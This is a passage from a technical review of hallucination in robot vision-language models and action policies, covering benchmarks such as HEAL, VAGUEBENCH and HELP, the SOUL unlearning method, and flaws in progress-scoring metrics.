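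Some failures would be hard to see even for a model trained on many of them. Suppose an image is 448 pixels wide and covers one metre of kitchen counter. A two-centimetre gap between the gripper and the mug is about 9 pixels wide, smaller than the 14-pixel patches that many vision encoders divide an image into. The encoder can still detect details within a patch, but the gap is a small part of its input. If the arm hides the gap, no amount of training will let the model see it in that image.

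At least some robot models retain useful evidence when they fail. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) estimates task progress from a VLA's internal activations using a linear probe, a weighted sum of those activations, and found that the activations remained informative even when the VLA failed. Training the probes requires only successful demonstrations, and the monitor detects a failure when progress deviates from the expected course. However, the monitor could be detecting that the robot has stalled without detecting that the gripper is empty. The result also concerns a VLA's own activations, so a VLM watching from a separate camera may have less information to use.

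### A missed grasp has no agreed progress value

Some of the apparent errors may come from the reference values. Progress in a successful demonstration has a natural scale from start to finish, but researchers have to decide how much progress a robot loses when it misses.

The method in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* lowers the target throughout each annotated error. The decrease per frame is

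$$\beta=\min\left(\alpha,\frac{v}{L}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which progress was rising before the error, $v$ is the progress reached and $L$ is the length of the error in frames. Suppose progress has reached 0.71 at a rate of 0.01 per frame, and the robot spends 15 frames on a missed grasp. The target falls to 0.56.

ROVER's distance formula can give the opposite result. In the earlier worked example, a gripper 10 cm above the mug had a progress value of 0.71. If it closes 5 cm to one side of the mug, it is nearer than before. With the same scale and simplifications, progress rises to

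$$\frac{35-7.5}{35}\approx 0.79.$$

A model that answers 0.75 is wrong by 0.04 on the distance scale and by 0.19 on the other. Neither scale is obviously correct, because the gripper is closer to the mug but has closed too early and has to open again.

The frames may also lack the information needed to judge an attempt. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that partial progress and failure can be hard to tell apart when a robot moves slowly, so its prompt gives the VLM the elapsed time and the time limit. A gripper still above the mug after 10 seconds may be on schedule for a one-minute task but too late to finish a 12-second one.

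Scoring only the direction of change avoids some of these problems. The benchmark in *HELP* (2026) tests judgements of whether progress has improved, stalled or regressed between neighbouring keyframes, and it separates near-perfect attempts from those with failed grasps, drops and recoveries. Even the direction can be debatable, as with the missed grasp. But this explanation covers only progress scores, because a claim such as "The robot is holding the mug" is false if the gripper is empty, however progress is scored.

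### Whether a long context strengthens the expectation

The instruction and early frames establish a familiar sequence, such as a robot approaching a mug, picking it up and carrying it to the sink. In a long recording, many frames of normal progress could then lead the model to assign a lower probability to a failure at the next step.

Suppose a model starts as if it had seen four successful grasps and one failure, so it gives the next grasp an 80% chance of success. If the gripper comes up empty and the frames favor a miss by 5 to 1, that probability falls to 44% and the model correctly reports a miss. If the recording first shows ten successful grasps, the model's counts would be 14 successes and one failure, and its starting probability would be 93%. The same frames would then lower it only to 74%, so the model would wrongly report a success.

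A longer recording can also reduce errors, because it may show the empty gripper more often or from a better angle. The effect depends on whether the extra frames support the expected sequence of events or show that it did not happen.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *NOAH*. They inserted clips from other sources into 1,000 videos of everyday activities, making 9,000 combined videos. They attribute many of the resulting errors to a narrative prior, a preference for a coherent story over what the video shows.

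In one experiment, three models received eight frames of an inserted clip on its own, then one frame of it among eight frames of the original video. Accuracy on questions about whether the inserted event was present fell from 67.8% to 58.3% for Video-LLaVA, from 75.0% to 65.1% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 93.7% to 83.0% for LLaVA-OneVision. This fits the idea that context makes models miss surprising events. But the models also received one frame of the event instead of eight, which could lower accuracy on its own. Testing them on one frame of the clip without the original video would separate the two effects.

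The evidence from complete videos is mixed. GPT-4o omitted 40.1% of the inserted events from its descriptions but only 26.3% of the original ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B showed a small difference in the other direction, omitting 34.4% of the inserted events and 39.3% of the original ones. LLaVA-OneVision more often ignored inserted clips that closely resembled the rest of the video. That would be a bad sign for robot monitoring, since a missed grasp usually looks much like the frames around it.

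Giving models more frames mostly reduced invented events. When Lee and colleagues raised the frame count from 8 to 64, the share of described events that hadn't happened fell from 36.7% to 21.5% for mPLUG-Owl3. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video, it fell from 43.1% to 34.4% at 32 frames, then rose to 36.7% at 64. These results are evidence against a simple rule that longer input strengthens the expectation. But they don't test the case that matters most for robots, because sampling more frames adds evidence of the surprising event as well as more normal footage.

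In the ROVER experiment, errors were especially common when an unusual state coincided with more than ten frames in context. A stronger expectation of normal progress could explain this, but so could the increasing length of the model's written answer. None of these experiments varied the amount of normal progress while keeping the failure the same, so it is an inference that normal progress earlier in a robot video makes a model more likely to overlook a later failure.

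### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could compare failures that are equally rare in the training data but differ in how easy they are to see. In one set of videos, the gripper would close just beside the mug, and in another it would knock the mug off the counter. Models should falsely report a grasp in both sets if expectation is the main cause, but mostly in the first set if visibility is. It is hard to check how rare each failure is in a commercial model's training data, so a small open model trained on a known mixture would be a better subject.

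Changing the instruction while keeping the video the same would test the effect of expectation more directly. The model could receive "pick up the mug", "push the mug aside" or no instruction, and then describe what the gripper is holding. Memmel and colleagues withhold the instruction from the model that describes the video because, they argue, knowing the task biases the description. Running the same model both ways would test this claim.

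Asking opposite questions would show whether a model is biased toward answering "yes" or toward reporting success. After a missed grasp, a model biased toward "yes" should give that answer to both "Is the gripper holding the mug?" and "Is the gripper empty?", while a model biased toward success should say "yes" only to the first. A simulator can record whether the gripper is holding the mug, so the result wouldn't depend on how progress is defined.

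To test the effect of rare training examples, researchers could add 1,000 failed attempts to one model's training data and 1,000 successful attempts to another's, then test both on a new type of failure. They could also tell an unmodified model that the robot misses half its grasps. If telling the model this removes most of the false reports of success, its expected success rate was probably too high. If only the training on failures helps, the model probably hadn't learned to recognise failures.

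The effect of context needs a separate test. The test could show a model the same 20 frames of a missed grasp after 0, 20 or 100 frames of normal progress, and have it answer once at the end. A control would replace the normal progress with the same number of idle frames. If the model made more false reports after normal progress than after idle footage, that would be direct evidence that a familiar sequence of steps strengthens the model's expectation of success.

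## Robots that plan or act on states that do not exist

Three studies measure errors in how robots plan and act. None varies the number of frames a model receives, so they can't show whether long video makes these errors more likely.

### Plans for objects that are not there

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on household tasks from two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. For each task, the models received a list of the objects in the scene and the states each object could be in. They had to turn the task into goals for a robot's planning software, such as "soap inside washing machine".

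The researchers then created 2,574 test prompts by changing either the task or the scene so that the two no longer matched. The four kinds of mismatch would look like this for a laundry task.

| Mismatch | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor injection | The task mentions a microwave that isn't in the scene | Ignore the microwave and plan as before |
| Object removal | The scene has no washing machine | Give no plan |
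| Synonym substitution | The scene lists a "washer" and "detergent" | Plan with the names in the list |
| Scene-task contradiction | The scene has only a table and a plate | Give no plan |

The main measure is the percentage of objects in the model's output that don't exist in the scene. The table shows it for five of the models in VirtualHome.

| Model | Original prompts | Distractor | Removal | Synonym | Contradiction |
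|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Chakraborty and colleagues report that the mismatches raised hallucination rates to as much as 40 times those on the original prompts. The percentages are a better guide than the multiples, which depend heavily on the starting rate. GPT-4o's rate rose 37-fold on contradictions, while Qwen-14B's in BEHAVIOR rose more than 150-fold, from 0.41% to 63.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash started at zero in VirtualHome, so its increase can't be expressed as a multiple.

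Contradictions gave the highest hallucination rates for most models, partly because of how the test works. If a model writes its usual laundry plan, only the washing machine is wrong after a removal, but every object is wrong after a contradiction. The synonym results also need careful interpretation, because a model that writes "washing machine" when the list has "washer" has probably understood the scene, although the planning software may fail to find the object.

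Models that avoided naming absent objects did not always produce sensible plans. In VirtualHome, researchers checked how often five larger models gave an empty plan or refused, counting only outputs that named no absent object. After a contradiction, all of these outputs should have been empty plans or refusals, but the share that were ranged from 17% for Mistral Large to 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. After a removal, the share was between 3% and 20%. One model turned on the shower because the scene had no washing machine. Another wrote that there was no cat to pick up, then planned to pick up a pair of trousers.

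These errors look like the case in the previous section where an expectation outweighs the evidence. They can't be errors of perception, because the models received the scene as an accurate written list. Two small reasoning models wrote that the washing machine wasn't on the list but that the task implied one, and then included it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on contradictions with its reasoning mode on (36.0%) than off (18.4%).

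Only one small side test in the study used images, and it covered the mildest mismatch. Three VLMs planned VirtualHome tasks that contained distractors. Their plans included 32 to 47% of the distractors when the models saw only an image, 30 to 41% when they had only the list, and 24 to 36% when they had both.

Feedback helped most when it was specific. After a contradiction, Llama-3-8B included 66% of the absent objects the researchers checked for. A general message that the answer didn't fit the scene lowered this to 59%, and naming the absent objects lowered it to 25%. A real robot could give feedback that names the absent objects only if another component already knew what was missing.

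### When the instruction leaves things out

People often give robots shorter instructions than the ones in benchmarks. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects planners. They took detailed instructions for AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, and removed wording they judged unnecessary. For example, "take the cup from the fridge" became "take the cup". They kept the 1,303 pairs of instructions for which three annotators agreed that the meaning hadn't changed and that the robot could still carry out the task.

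All six systems tested completed fewer tasks with the shorter version. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 49.1% to 39.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 43.5% to 28.4%. On average, the systems lost 8 percentage points, or about 20% of their original success rate. Empty plans became more common in five of the six systems, rising on average from 12.4% to 17.9% of cases.

In HEAL, an empty plan is often correct, but here it is always a failure because every task is possible. A planner that only learned to refuse more often would do better on HEAL and worse here.

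The kind of detail also mattered. Success fell from 33.3% to 13.0% when the shorter instruction referred to objects indirectly, and from 61.9% to 47.7% when it left out where the object was. The losses were larger on physical robots, where success over 270 trials fell from 77.8% with full instructions to 45.9% with short ones, even though the tasks were easier than in the simulator.

Qu and colleagues distinguish this effect from hallucination in the usual sense, I think rightly. A planner that picks the wrong cup may have seen every cup correctly but misjudged which one the user meant. Some of the shorter instructions may also allow more than one reasonable reading. In the physical test, "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" became "put the earphones on the table", which omits how many earphones there are and where to find them.

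Another prompt told the model to focus on the target object and its final state, and not to assume unstated details. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's relative loss from shortening the instructions shrank from 34.7% to 11.3%, but its success on the full instructions fell from 43.5% to 40.0%.

### Carrying a mug that is still on the counter

A VLA can make the same kind of error without a written plan. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define state hallucination as a policy continuing to act on a robot-object state that it hasn't achieved. They count three kinds of event:

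- **Grasp hallucination:** the gripper closes in free space without touching the target object.
- **Transport hallucination:** after a failed or hallucinated grasp, the closed gripper moves on towards the destination without the object.
- **Place hallucination:** the gripper opens at the destination without holding the target object.

A failed grasp that touches the object is an ordinary failure, not a grasp hallucination. For example, the gripper might clip the rim of a mug and the mug might slip away. If the robot then moves to the sink as if it were carrying the mug, that is a transport hallucination.

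This rule makes grasp hallucinations easy to label but hard to interpret. A gripper that closes one centimetre from the mug may only have been aimed badly. If it had been slightly closer, it would have touched the mug and the attempt would not have counted as a hallucination. Transport and place hallucinations are better evidence that the policy is acting on a false state, because by then the robot has had time to respond to the empty gripper.

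The researchers tested OpenVLA, an open model that generates movements as a series of tokens, on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with altered lighting and backgrounds. They tested a second, newer policy, π0.5, which generates movements by gradually refining random noise, on tasks in RoboCasa, the kitchen simulator from the ROVER experiment. At least one state hallucination occurred in 70% of OpenVLA's rollouts and 40% of π0.5's.

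In most of π0.5's hallucinations, the gripper closed on air. Transport hallucinations occurred in 7.6% of its rollouts and place hallucinations in 1.9%, compared with 38% and 16% for OpenVLA. OpenVLA completed the task in 26% of all rollouts, and in 10% of all rollouts it did so after recovering from a hallucinated state.

A robot model can act as if it has picked up a mug that it failed to grasp, even without processing a long video. The released version of OpenVLA reads one camera image at a time, so a crowded visual context can't cause the error. But it also has no record of the missed grasp, so it must infer from the current image whether the gripper is holding the mug.

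### Looking inside the policy

Lee and colleagues added up the attention from the policy's movement-producing tokens to each part of the image just before events such as a grasp. Attention concentrated on the gripper and the target in successful attempts without hallucination, but in failures with hallucination, less of it went to those areas and more went to the background.

This evidence is correlational and comes from representative images, not statistics over all attempts. Poor attention could have caused the missed grasp, or something else, such as unusual lighting or an unfamiliar arm position, could have caused both.

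To look for a more specific signal, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the policy's internal activations as a list of features from which it can reconstruct them. The list had 4,096 features, and at most 100 could be active for any one visual token. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to correspond to a more recognisable pattern than a single activation in the original network does.

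They then scored each feature in each region of the image, such as the gripper or the target object, in four steps:

1. Average the feature's activation over the visual tokens in the region at each moment.
2. Take its highest value during the rollout.
3. Average these peaks over hallucinated failures ($H$), clean successes ($C$) and failures without hallucination ($N$).
4. Subtract the mean of the other two outcomes from the hallucinated one:

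$$s^{\text{hall}}=H-\frac{C+N}{2}.$$

Suppose a feature in the gripper region has average peaks of 0.8 in hallucinated failures, 0.1 in clean successes and 0.3 in other failures. Its score is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. Without the other failures in the comparison, a feature that was active whenever anything went wrong would look like a sign of hallucination.

The score for choosing which features to suppress adds two terms. One is the gap between hallucinated and other failures, $H-N$. The other subtracts a matching score for success, $C-(H+N)/2$. Together they simplify to

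$$s^{\text{forget}}=2.5H-1.5C-N,$$

or 1.55 in the example. The selection therefore penalises activity during clean successes more heavily than activity during other failures, which should help protect features the robot needs.

A high score shows when a feature is active, but not what it represents. A feature that peaks as the gripper closes on air could equally encode the false belief that the mug is held or the correct belief that the gripper is empty.

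### Unlearning the behaviour

The proposed remedy, SOUL (Sparse feature pOlicy UnLearning), trains the policy to produce less of some features and more of others. The researchers chose the five feature-region pairs with the highest forget scores and the five most associated with clean success. Training then minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\!\left(z_{\text{forget}}^{2}\right)}_{\text{on hallucinated failures}}-\lambda\,\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\!\left(z_{\text{retain}}\right)}_{\text{on clean successes}},$$

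where $z$ is a feature's activation and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The autoencoder stayed fixed, as did the policy's original weights. Only a small set of added weights changed, and once training ended the robot could run without the autoencoder.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues tried gradient ascent, a common way to make a model forget. It trains the policy to become worse at predicting the actions in the hallucinated failures. The table gives the percentage of rollouts with each outcome.

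| Outcome | OpenVLA, original | Gradient ascent | SOUL | π0.5, original | Gradient ascent | SOUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state hallucination | 70.0 | 84.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 22.9 |
| Grasp | 70.0 | 84.0 | 44.0 | 39.0 | 60.0 | 22.9 |
| Transport | 38.0 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Place | 16.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Task success | 26.0 | 0.0 | 58.0 | 41.9 | 4.8 | 54.3 |
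| Success without hallucination | 16.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 39.0 | 3.8 | 52.4 |

SOUL cut state hallucination from 55.0% to 33.5% and raised success without hallucination from 27.5% to 52.2%, averaged over the two policies. Gradient ascent nearly destroyed both policies. Its zero rates for place hallucination occurred only because the robot failed earlier in the task.

All the percentages are consistent with samples of 50 rollouts for OpenVLA and 105 for π0.5. If those were the sample sizes, and the rollouts before and after training were independent, the reductions in hallucination would be 26 ± 19 percentage points for OpenVLA and 17 ± 12 for π0.5. Training probably did reduce hallucination, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

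Gradient ascent is also a weak baseline because it teaches the policy what to avoid but not what to do instead. SOUL uses successful rollouts as well as failures, so a fairer comparison would be ordinary further training on those same successes.

One of the study's variations gives better evidence that suppression matters. Training without the part that strengthens success features still lowered average hallucination to 36.8%, although success without hallucination reached only 48.3%. So most of the reduction came from suppressing the selected features. Suppressing five randomly chosen features instead would show whether the selection mattered.

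SOUL turned 40% of failed attempts into successes. On average, it preserved 89% of originally successful attempts and hallucination-free events, but lost the rest.

The researchers also ran 50 rollouts on a physical Franka arm across the two models. Success without hallucination rose by an average of 20 percentage points, and failures with hallucination fell by 22. If each model had 25 rollouts, a 20-point gain is only five rollouts.

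All of these tests use pick-and-place tasks, where grasping, carrying and releasing follow a fixed order. Wiping a table or turning a tap has no such sequence, so the three definitions would need replacing for those tasks. The method also needs labelled outcomes and a map of which pixels belong to which object. A simulator supplies the map automatically, but the researchers had to make it by hand for the real images.

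### Another definition of hallucinated action

*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) defines an action hallucination as an action that breaks physical or environmental constraints, such as moving the arm through a solid object or beyond its joint limits. It defines a plan hallucination as a sequence of actions that contains such a violation or fails to reach the goal. This differs from hallucination in the sense of planning or acting on a state that does not exist, and the same attempt often counts as a hallucination in one sense but not the other.

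| Attempt | State hallucination (Lee and colleagues) | Action hallucination (Soh and Lim) | Plan hallucination (Soh and Lim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closes on air, then "carries" the mug to the sink | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
| Fingers touch the mug, it slips, and the robot stops | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Robot holds the mug but drives it into the tap | No | Yes | Yes |

The entries include "usually" because the answer depends on the constraints. For tasks that need precise contact, Soh and Lim count any action outside the required tolerance as a hallucination, which would include a missed grasp.

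Their mathematical analysis assumes that the policy knows the true state of the scene, which excludes perception errors. They find three reasons why a policy could still produce invalid actions.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can generate a physically impossible movement when there are several separate ways to do a task. Suppose a robot arm can pass a tap on the left or the right. Many VLAs turn random noise into a movement through a continuous function, so a small change in the noise makes a small change in the movement. If some noise sends the arm left and some sends it right, some noise in between must send it into the tap.

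The bound depends on $\epsilon=W/L$, where $W$ measures the width of the forbidden gap and $L$ how fast the movement can change with the noise. For a policy that splits its valid movements evenly between two routes, and whose smoothness limit holds for all noise, the bound reduces to

$$H\ge 1-2\Phi(-\epsilon),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\epsilon=0.1$, at least 8% of movements are invalid. More training data doesn't remove this limit. The policy can give up one route, or it can make a discrete choice between left and right before it generates the movement.

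Precision is a separate difficulty. If a grasp must be accurate in two dimensions, halving the tolerance cuts the area of acceptable positions to a quarter, so the policy must concentrate its movements four times as densely to succeed as often. Soh and Lim show that this is easier when a movement is refined over many small steps, as models like π0.5 do.

Small risks compound over long tasks. If each step has at most a 98% chance of keeping the goal within reach, a 50-step task succeeds at most $0.98^{50}\approx 36\%$ of the time. "Horizon" here means the number of actions, not the number of video frames.

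The theory shows that a robot can act wrongly even when it knows the scene perfectly, so a missed grasp alone doesn't prove that the policy misperceived anything. But the argument about separate routes doesn't explain the OpenVLA results, because OpenVLA chooses discrete tokens and still hallucinated states in most of its rollouts.

### False belief or replayed motion

Papers also differ in what they call hallucination. *STAR* (2026), a method for adjusting VLAs while they run, applies the term to policies that attend to distractors or act on the wrong object. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) applies it to models that generate images of the future, when those images look plausible but have diverged from reality. Such a model makes no verbal claim, but an observer can compare its image of a mug in a gripper with what happens. A policy outputs only movements,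 so any claim about the mug is the observer's interpretation of them.

A simpler explanation is that the policy repeats a motion it has learned, whether or not the object is there. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene, and the policy still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the robot made almost the same movements as before. They call some of these failures hallucinations but attribute them to memorisation.

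These examples don't rule out false perception. When the usual objects are in view, a policy could infer the task from the scene without using the instruction. Training on successful demonstrations also doesn't show it what to do when the bottle is missing, so reaching for the usual place may be the only response it has learned.

*VREgo* (2026) tests how one policy uses its inputs. The policy learned from 40 demonstrations recorded with a virtual-reality headset, and one of its inputs is whether the gripper is currently closed. Changing that input reversed the policy's next grasp command in 146 of 155 cases, while blanking the camera image had no effect on the command. After a missed grasp, a policy like this would keep its gripper closed because it was already closed, wherever the mug was. The evidence comes from one small policy in one layout, so it shows that a policy can behave this way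 but does not show that OpenVLA or π0.5 does.

Missing training examples may be enough to explain some failures. The winning entry in a 2025 robot competition, described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), often closed its gripper on air and then got stuck. Its training data contained almost no cases of a robot reopening the gripper after closing it. The team added a rule that opened the gripper if it was closed at a stage of the task where it was never closed in the demonstrations. Success roughly doubled on selected tasks where missed grasps were common. The rule doesn't use the image, so it added the missing response without correcting any misperception of the object.

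"State hallucination" is a reasonable name for behaviour that an observer can count, but using it as an explanation requires evidence that the policy represents the object as held. Researchers could look for that evidence in a simulator by deleting the mug from the gripper halfway to the sink. If the arm stopped or turned back, the policy would be responding to its visual input. If the arm carried on, researchers could check whether the policy's internal activations still indicated a held mug or had changed to indicate an empty gripper. A change would mean that the policy had the right information and didn't use it, which is plausible given the earlier finding that a VLA's activations can remain informative about progress while the robot fails.

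## How hallucination is scored on robot video

Researchers score hallucination by comparing a model's output with a reference, which may be a simulator's record, human labels, the order of the frames or another language model's verdict. The choice of reference can reverse the result. On one common measure, a model that ignores the video gets a perfect score, and one that correctly reports a dropped mug loses points.

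### Simulator state

Software can check a claim such as "the robot is holding the mug" against a simulator's record. It can also detect errors a person might overlook, such as a gripper closing a few millimetres from a handle.

The simulator's record covers only what is simulated. If liquid isn't simulated, for example, evaluators can't use the record to catch a false report of a spill. The record also contains facts that the camera doesn't show, so a model gets full credit for a lucky guess about a hidden mug and none for answering "I can't tell." To measure whether the video supports a claim, evaluators would also have to mark the frames in which the robot's arm hides the contact point.

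Even with an exact reference, the way errors are added up can mislead. One of the measures that Schroeder and colleagues used for progress estimates is the distance

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat p_t-p_t)^2},$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the predicted progress at frame $t$, $p_t$ is the true progress and $T$ is the number of frames. On near-expert videos, all three of their methods stayed below 200 for most groups of tasks. A distance of 200 means a typical error of 37 percentage points per frame in a 30-frame video, but 26 points in a 60-frame one. It is also a loose standard. If true progress rises evenly, answering 50% at every frame of a 30-frame video gives a distance of about 160.

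### Why frame order misleads

Real videos come without a simulator's record, so researchers often use time as a stand-in for progress. Value-order correlation (VOC), which the developers of GVL introduced, is the rank correlation between a model's progress estimates and the frame numbers:

$$\text{VOC}=\rho_S\big((\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_T),\,(1,\dots,T)\big).$$

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho_S$ replaces each value with its position in the sorted list, then computes an ordinary correlation. On a successful demonstration, a low VOC means that the model's estimates jump around or that it failed to recover the order of the shuffled frames. But any series that rises at every frame scores exactly 1, including the output of a program that only counts frames.

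Suppose a robot carries a mug most of the way to the sink, drops it and starts to recover. The table compares true progress with a straight-line prediction, in percent.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rank of true progress | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Straight-line prediction | 0 | 14 | 29 | 43 | 57 | 71 | 86 | 100 |

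Equal values share their average rank. The straight line has ranks 1 to 8, the same as the frame numbers, so its VOC is 1. To compare it with the truth, we subtract the mean rank of 4.5 from both sets of ranks, multiply them frame by frame and add up the products, which gives 12. The squared deviations add up to 42 for the prediction and 39 for the truth, so

$$\rho_S=\frac{12}{\sqrt{42\times 39}}\approx 0.30.$$

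A model that reported the true value at every frame would have a correlation of 1 with the truth but a VOC of 0.30, so VOC wrongly ranks it below the straight line. Mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and true progress, ranks the two correctly, with 27 points for the straight line and 0 for the accurate model.

A low VOC is also ambiguous when nobody has labelled the video's quality, because it could mean that the robot failed or that the model misjudged the robot's progress. On RoboNet, a collection of real videos in which robots move without clear goals, ROVER's correlation with frame number was 0.109 and GVL's was −0.212. Schroeder and colleagues link such low values to the poor quality of the attempts, yet they treat ROVER's higher values on human demonstrations as better performance. Both readings are reasonable, but they depend on knowing how good the video is.

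### Real mistakes in ReSTEP

ReSTEP, the October 2026 dataset from *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, annotates real robots' mistakes frame by frame. It has 3,156 episodes, about 15.7 hours of recordings. In one task, a robot turns parcels so their labels face up. In the other, it picks up medicine bottles, scans them and places them in a basket.

| | Parcels | Medicine bottles |
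|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,953 | 1,203 |
| Episodes with a mistake | 18 | 245 |
| Frames with a stage label | 584,348 | 699,433 |
| Error frames | 461 | 22,002 |
| Average length of an error | 0.9 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Test episodes | 196 | 120 |
| Test episodes with a mistake | 1 | 25 |

The bottle task has more mistakes partly because, in 244 episodes, a policy controlled the robot until an operator stepped in. Of these episodes, 179 contain a mistake. The mistakes include empty grasps and dropped objects. A sampler that takes one frame per second could miss a parcel error of average length.

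Every episode in ReSTEP ends in success, so a model that always reports success at the end is always right. ReSTEP therefore can't show how often a model reports that a robot finished a task when it didn't.

The researchers recognise the problem with VOC, so they use a rank correlation with targets that fall during mistakes. This works only if the test contains enough mistakes, and only one of the 196 parcel test episodes contains any. In the other 195, the target rises throughout, so a method that only counted frames would score 1 on each. Even if it scored −1 on the episode with the mistake, its average would be 0.99. SARM, the existing method in the comparison, scored 0.988.

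The bottle test has the same weakness. SARM had the best correlation, at 0.978. A frame counter would match that if it averaged 0.89 on the 25 episodes with mistakes, which it probably would. An average bottle episode has about 580 labelled frames, and one with a mistake has about 90 error frames. If those 90 frames are a single setback in the middle, and the target falls during it as fast as it rose before, a frame counter has a correlation of about 0.94. These correlations therefore can't show that a model noticed the mistakes.

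A low mean absolute error is harder to achieve by counting, because the target depends on how long each stage takes. But averaging the error across episodes also hides mistakes. If ignoring mistakes added 10 points to a model's error in every affected episode, its average error would rise by 2.1 points on the bottle test and by only 0.05 points on the parcel test.

The targets also fall no faster than they rose, so when a bottle slips and lands within a fraction of a second, the target may decline slowly over the whole period labelled as an error. A model that lowers its estimate immediately is penalised for being faster than the target.

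ReSTEP's 418 labelled error intervals are more useful than the progress curve for measuring hallucination. An evaluator could ask the model whether the robot is holding the object during each interval and report those answers separately from the rest. This would first require labelling whether the object is in the gripper, because an error label alone doesn't show this.

### Human labels for setbacks and failed endings

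The Video Progress Benchmark, which *HELP* introduced in July 2026, contains many more setbacks. Of its 3,515 test videos, 1,429 include at least one drop in progress. About half of the videos come from the team's own recordings, for which operators deliberately caused failed grasps, dropped objects and other mistakes. Most of the rest come from DROID, a public collection of real robot videos.

In *HELP*, annotators first divide the task into steps. They then mark the frames where the task's state changes and give each a value from −100 to 100, with negative values for states worse than the start. Software fills in the values for the frames in between by linear interpolation. People can label real video and judge whether a movement helps with the task, which distance alone can't show. But *HELP* doesn't report how closely annotators agree on how many points to deduct for a mistake.

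The benchmark reports VOC only for "expert" videos, those without a labelled drop in progress. A video in which the robot stalls can still count as expert. For videos with such a drop, the benchmark uses rank correlation with the human labels.

It also has a measure that a frame counter can't easily exploit. Evaluators sort all the steps between neighbouring labelled frames by how far the model's estimate fell, with the largest falls first. Average precision (AP) is then

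$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{k}{r_k},$$

where $N$ is the number of real drops and $r_k$ is the position of the $k$th real drop in the sorted list. If the only two real drops are in positions 1 and 4, AP is $(1/1+2/4)/2=75\%$. A random order gives roughly the share of steps that are real drops.

The table shows results for three general-purpose models and for VLAC-CUT, the team's own model. The correlations are averages over tasks that do and don't appear in VLAC-CUT's training data.

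| Method | VOC, no setbacks | Correlation with labels, setbacks | AP for drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, frames in order | 0.98 | 0.73 | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, frames in order | 0.98 | 0.77 | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, frames in order | 0.99 | 0.76 | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, shuffled frames | 0.58 | 0.47 | 10.8% |
| VLAC-CUT | 0.99 | 0.83 | 39.5% |

The models with ordered frames have almost solved the problem as measured by VOC, but their AP of 22% shows that they are still poor at recognising drops in progress. The weakest methods in the full comparison had an AP of about 9%, which is probably close to what random ordering would give, so 22% is only around twice chance.

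Ordered frames seem to help Gemini 3.5 Flash recognise setbacks. AP rose from 10.8% to 22.0%, which frame counting can't easily explain because steady counting produces no drops. Counting could explain the higher correlation, however. The AP result complicates the case for shuffling the frames, as GVL does.

Better perception could explain VLAC-CUT's lead, but so could its training data. It trained on 24,652 other videos labelled by the same project, so it had learned how many points the project's annotators tend to deduct for a mistake. This knowledge affects the size of its errors most, and AP less, because AP depends only on the order of the predicted changes.

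The benchmark also tests whether models recognise a finished task. Both the labels and the predictions count an attempt as finished if its final progress is at least 90. Gemini 3.5 Flash with ordered frames had the highest accuracy, at 86.7%, but most of the attempts were successful. We can estimate from the published scores how many failures it missed.

*HELP* reports the overall accuracy $A$ and an F1 score for unfinished attempts, $F$, which combines precision and recall. Together they give the share of all videos that a model correctly judged unfinished:

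$$u=\frac{F(1-A)}{2(1-F)}.$$

Applying the same formula to the F1 score for finished attempts gives the share of videos correctly judged finished. One method correctly judged 16.8% of the videos to be unfinished, so at least 16.8% are unfinished. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged 81.8% to be finished, so at most 18.2% are unfinished. These limits give the ranges below.

| Method | Accuracy | Finished attempts recognised | Unfinished attempts recognised |
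|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, frames in order | 67.8% | 68–69% | 62–67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, frames in order | 86.2% | 96–97% | 36–40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, frames in order | 86.7% | 98–100% | 27–29% |
| VLAC-CUT | 84.3% | 87–88% | 68–73% |

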